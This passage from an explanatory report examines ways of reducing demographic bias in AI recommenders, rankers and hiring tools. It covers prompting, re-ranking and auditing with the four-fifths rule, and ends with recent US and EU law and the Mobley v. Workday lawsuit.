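| None | 58.0% | 17.8 |
| Gender only | 39.7% | 0.9 |
| Age only | 38.2% | 0.6 |
| Occupation only | 38.6% | 1.7 |
| All three | 56.1% | 0.17 |

Removing three attributes lowered accuracy by 2 points, while removing only one lowered it by 18 to 20. This is probably because the repair step was used only when removing several attributes at once, which is the only case where the paper describes it. If so, projection alone lowers accuracy sharply here, and the trained modules recover most of the loss.

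How the projection compares with other methods depends on the dataset. UP5, an earlier recommender that trains against a classifier much as AdvBert does, was less accurate than the projection on MovieLens. But on a dataset of insurance customers, with three attributes removed, UP5 ranked the right product first 81.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the projection, and its leakage was only 0.74 points.

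Recommendations may still be skewed by gender even when leakage is low. Men and women in MovieLens watch different mixes of genres, so accurate predictions of their next film should still correlate with gender. Since leakage is near zero and accuracy is almost unchanged, the classifier may have missed some of the gender information, or that information may reach the output by another route. Comparing the genres recommended to men and women before and after the correction would be more informative than using another classifier.

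### Asking for fair recommendations

Instructions are the only correction that an ordinary user can make, and they work with any language model. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested three of them on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

- A role: the model is an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate.
- A general instruction: reflect on possible biases and keep the recommendations fair to every group.
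- A specific instruction: the same request, but naming gender or age as the bias to avoid.

The models received ten news stories or job advertisements from a real user's history and suggested five more. The prompt referred to the person as "this user", by a pronoun such as "her", or by a role such as "a senior citizen". As in the FaiRLLM test, the fairness scores compare groups by how similar each group's list is to the plain list, which here is the one for "this user".

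The best result was for Llama's job recommendations across age groups. With the general instruction, the standard deviation of the groups' similarity scores fell 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054.

It is unclear how much this reduced quality, because the paper's table and text disagree. The researchers measured quality by how close the suggested titles were in meaning to jobs the user had applied for, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the table, the general instruction lowered Llama's score for "this user" from 0.419 to 0.341, and its score for "a senior citizen" from 0.413 to 0.263. The text attributes Llama's poor results on jobs to the role prompt instead. If the text is right and the table's columns are in the wrong order, the general instruction lowered the scores only to 0.404 and 0.357. In both cases, the score for "a senior citizen" fell more than the score for "this user".

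The fairness measure can also improve when naming a group changes the recommendations more. If two groups' lists have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the plain list, the difference is 0.4. If an instruction reduces both similarities to 0.1, the difference is zero and the model counts as perfectly fair, even though naming either group now changes almost everything it recommends. Something similar happened with age in the news test, where similarities were near zero for every age group and the fairness scores looked excellent.

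Other combinations got worse. For Gemma's job recommendations, the largest difference between pronouns in the share of titles in common rose from 0.061 without an instruction to between 0.167 and 0.180 with one. The specific instruction also caused the models to overcorrect on news. When told to avoid gender bias for "her", they recommended stories about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same.

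These failures are consistent with what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring, where instructions that worked in a bare prompt stopped working once the prompt described a real company. An instruction mentions the attribute but doesn't specify what fairness requires, so the result depends on the model. Teams that rely on such instructions should test them with the exact prompts they will use, and retest whenever those prompts change.

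### Re-ranking the finished list

Re-ranking leaves the model alone and changes only the order of its results. LinkedIn has used it in its search tool for recruiters since its 2018 trial. Geyik and colleagues describe the rule, which fills the list from the top:

1. Multiply each group's target share by the position to be filled. Rounding the result down gives the fewest members the group may have by that position, and rounding it up gives the most.
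2. If any group would fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

Suppose 40% of qualified candidates are women. The five highest scores, from 0.95 down to 0.86, belong to men, and the best two women have 0.85 and 0.80. Men take the first two places. By the third place, the list needs at least one woman (40% of 3 is 1.2, rounded down to 1), so the woman with 0.85 moves up. A man takes fourth place. At fifth place the minimum rises to two, so the second woman takes it. The top five now has three men and two women instead of five men.

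In the three-week trial, half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw re-ranked lists. The share of searches in which both genders met their minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the average skew of the more underrepresented gender went from −0.259 to −0.011, meaning its share was about 23% below target before and 1% below afterwards. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered favourably changed significantly.

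Geyik and colleagues' result is good for LinkedIn's business, but it does not show that women benefited, because they report only total messages. If recruiters saw more women and still wrote to the same men, the totals would be the same.

LinkedIn corrected the list rather than the model for practical reasons. The company replaces its models often, and the same code works with any model. Other rules, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company, also change the list after the model has scored it and could undo an earlier correction. Geyik and colleagues recommend re-ranking as a "fail-safe" alongside efforts to fix the data and the model.

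Re-ranking does not correct the model's scores. If the model gives lower scores to people with career breaks, women who took time off to raise children will still rank below other women, and few of them will reach the top of the list. Re-ranking also cannot add a candidate the search missed. LinkedIn's version corrects for gender only, so Black or older candidates can remain as far down the list as before.

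Geyik and colleagues prove that their rule always meets the minimums for up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more. Correcting for two attributes at once can be enough to cause this, since two genders and two ethnic groups combine into four groups. They also offer an algorithm that always meets the minimums, though in their simulations it departed further from the model's original ranking.

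A more recent audit suggests that problems remain. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected results for many occupations and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. They found minority groups underrepresented near the top of the results for many searches. Inferred attributes contain errors, and LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019, so the finding does not prove that re-ranking failed, but it does make the 2018 figures poor evidence of how the service treats candidates now.

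### Comparing the corrections

An employer who rents a hosted language model can change only the prompt and the final list. If the employer knows each applicant's group, re-ranking the list is more dependable than changing the prompt, because it guarantees a result that anyone can check by counting. A company that runs its own model has better options. It could edit the model or train it against a classifier, then re-rank the output if a skew remains. The accuracy losses in the table come from different tests on different tasks, so they do not show which method reduces accuracy the least.

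| Method | What the team must be able to change | Labels it needs | Cost in accuracy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | The ranker's training | Gender of the right passages, from a word list | 2% to 15% fewer queries with the right passage in the top ten | Larger model's lean in the top ten did not improve; one version widened the gap |
| Training against a classifier | The ranker's training | Gendered and neutral texts, plus sensitive queries for choosing a version | None measurable if mild, 18% to 22% of NDCG at full strength | Does not distinguish male from female passages |
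| Backpack control weight | The ranker's design | Pairs of gendered words | Under 3% of mean reciprocal rank | Most of the lean remains |
| Concept editing | The model's activations | Example prompts for each group | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU | Shifts acceptance rates; covers only the attributes edited |
| Projection with repair | The recommender's embeddings and added modules | Users' gender, age or occupation | About 2 points on MovieLens | Effect on the recommended lists unknown |
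| Anti-bias instructions | The prompt | None | Varies by model and prompt | Fail in realistic prompts; can widen gaps or overcorrect |
| Re-ranking | The final list | Each candidate's group and a target share | No significant change in recruiters' messages | Leaves scores, order within groups and missing candidates as they were |

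## Checking that a correction holds

A correction tends to look best on the test its developers used while building it. Anti-bias instructions closed the gaps in bare hiring prompts but failed once the prompt described a real company. Before accepting a correction, a team should therefore test it on people, queries and prompts that were not used to design it.

### What to measure first

Fresh data matters because the best score among many versions is partly due to luck. Suppose a team trains 160 versions of a ranker, all equally skewed, and measures the skew of each with an independent random error of about 1 percentage point. The version with the best score will look about 2.7 points less skewed than it is. Measuring that version again on new queries removes this underestimate.

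The new test should include combined groups, such as Black women, and use the job descriptions and cut-offs that will apply in practice. It should also set a limit on skew in either direction. A ranker that used to favour men by 6 points and now favours women by 6 is just as skewed, but it would pass a test that only checks for an advantage to men.

The same report should include ranking quality, broken down by group where possible. An overall average can understate a loss that falls more heavily on one group, as it did on "a senior citizen" in the test of fairness prompts.

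Selection rates for small groups have wide confidence intervals, which teams often leave out. If a model selects 20 of 40 applicants from a small group and 55% of a very large one, the ratio of the two rates is 0.91, which looks fine. But the 95% interval for the small group's rate runs from about 35% to 65%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.19. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take nearly 400 applicants from the small group. Forty are too few to show whether the correction holds, so "no significant difference" should not count as a pass.

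### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark comes from US employment law. Under guidelines from 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get through:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, suggests adverse impact. Because the comparison is with whichever group does best, the rule works in both directions. The difference should also be statistically significant, which usually means a z of at least 1.96:

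z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The table applies the rule to two invented positions.

| | Group one selected | Group two selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 for group two | 2.67 |
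| Second position | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 for group two | 0.90 |
| Both pooled | 80 of 400 (20%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 0.71 for group one | 2.65 |

Group two does worse in both positions, but the pooled figures show significant adverse impact against group one because most of group two applied for the position where the employer accepts more people. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would tell the employer to help group one instead of group two.

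The second position fails the ratio test but not the significance test, because only 37 applicants were successful. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 2.8. An employer with few applicants can therefore treat a group badly for a long time without meeting both conditions.

For a ranked list, the result also depends on the cut-off. In the earlier hiring example, women's scores averaged a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is then 0.92 if the cut-off admits 80% of the men, 0.74 if it admits 20%, and 0.65 if it admits 5%.

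### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Models from one company, pymetrics, screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022.

Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Because these models learned from game results rather than web data, the study is evidence about how to audit a screening model, not about how bias carries over from web data.

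| Applicants | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact | The same, adjusted for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every group passed comfortably when the positions were pooled, as the vendor's own researchers had reported earlier. When the positions were checked separately, about one in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Grouping the positions by type of occupation again hid most of the failures, as only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

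The last column is adjusted because hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a stricter standard for significance so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues note that the unadjusted figures may be equally relevant in law, since an agency can investigate one employer without considering the others.

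If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of 39,986 applications would have been recommended, an average gap of 29 percentage points. This probably overstates the true gap somewhat, because positions where chance widened the gap were more likely to be flagged.

Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it, so the result is a problem for anyone relying on a correction. Outside researchers paid by the company had inspected seven models and found that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that the people in the company's tests differed from those who later applied. This can't be confirmed from the study, but a team can guard against it by repeating the test on actual applicants after release.

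Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 did. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so adverse impact here is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the selection was unjustified.

Checking each position separately still misses the harm to people who are rejected for every position they apply to. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 with independent decisions. Detecting this pattern requires following the same person across employers, which a single employer cannot do.

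### Bias on part of a dataset

Pooling causes the same trouble in image search. *From Global to Local* scored 29 CLIP models on captioned web photographs by how unevenly each found the right caption for different groups. The researchers then clustered the images by their embeddings and kept five clusters that the models shared, each with at least 100 images. The table shows how well the models' bias ranking on the whole dataset matched their ranking on each cluster, where 1 would be a perfect match.

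| Images | Gender bias | Skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs were statistically significant, so choosing the model with the lowest overall bias would give little assurance about its results for sports or music.

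Some of the mismatch is probably noise. If a cluster has 50 pictures of women and a model finds the right caption for 80% of them, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so models with similar true bias will swap ranks by chance. With 29 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. The study shows that a model's overall score is a poor predictor of its scores on individual clusters, but not how much its real bias varies between clusters. The score also ignores direction, so two models with the same score could favour opposite genders. A team running a sports photo archive should measure signed skew on enough sports photographs to get a stable estimate.

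### When the demographic labels are guesses

All these checks require knowing who belongs to which group. Companies often lack that information and infer it from names or faces. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested what happens when a re-ranking algorithm uses these guesses. They took public rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes, and used the LinkedIn algorithm designed to meet its minimums for any number of groups. They re-ranked each list first with the best available labels and then with labels from several inference tools.

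The re-ranking algorithm brought each group's share close to its target when it used the best labels. The chess rankings were much less fair when it used inferred labels, and one pair of name-based tools left the list less fair than it had been without correction. Those tools had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. Men who were actually Hispanic had a smaller share of the top places after the re-ranking than before it.

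As in the counts of web images, labelling errors harm small groups most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates belong to a group, and a tool recognises 60% of them but also mislabels 4% of everyone else as members. It will label 68 people as members, 30 correctly and 38 wrongly. The re-ranker then fills the group's places from these 68, highest scores first. If the model already scores the group too low, most of those places will go to people who don't belong to it.

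NDCG hardly changed in any version, so measuring ranking quality did not reveal the problem. The company's own fairness report might have missed it too. The algorithm meets its targets for the labels it receives, so it will pass an audit that uses the same labels. An independent check needs labels from another source, preferably the candidates themselves.

The damage varied between datasets. For the equestrian athletes, most re-rankings with inferred labels came fairly close to the one with the best labels, although individual groups still lost out. Even the best labels were imperfect, because crowd workers had judged race from photographs. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred demographics in fair ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate. Self-reported data is more trustworthy, but most people may not supply it, as the pymetrics records show.

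### What the law requires

US law on adverse impact, also called disparate impact, does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Traditionally, the applicant first shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose equally well. Tests of corrected models matter most at this last step, because a version with less skew and equal ranking quality is such an alternative.

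Federal agencies have been abandoning the disparate impact doctrine. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service). In the office's view, the guidelines create liability without regard to intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. That objection bears directly on re-ranking, which moves candidates up because of their group. The EEOC later asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate impact cases, for reasons given in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

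The statute is still in force, and applicants can still sue. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch and does not bind the courts. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act remain one of the few ways to hold automated hiring systems to account. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such systems, so she is defending her own approach. The four-fifths ratio is still a sensible internal warning sign for employers, but it is a less certain guide to what a federal agency will pursue.

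New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use these tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool can do badly and remain legal under that law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers, which is the calculation that made every group at pymetrics look fine. They also cite research showing that employers have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the law's penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

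The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers' duties will include examining their training and test data for possible biases. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring tools, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

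### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched US lawsuit over automated screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and received only rejections, some within hours. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, the bias would come from employers' records, as at pymetrics, and not necessarily from the web.

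Mobley's resume lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race. Such cues affected the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested, but the models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In July 2024, the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday can be liable as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, 2025). In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. The standard at that stage is lenient, and the court examines the evidence more closely if the defendant later asks it to break up the group, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

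On November 10, 2026, Workday moved to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and opposed the plaintiffs' September request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that employers make the decisions. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over in the case does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

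Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for either side. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, so over 90% of applications would end without an offer even if every tool were fair. Comparing selection rates by age, position by position, between employers with and without the feature would be much stronger evidence, but it requires records of who was scored and how old they were. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.
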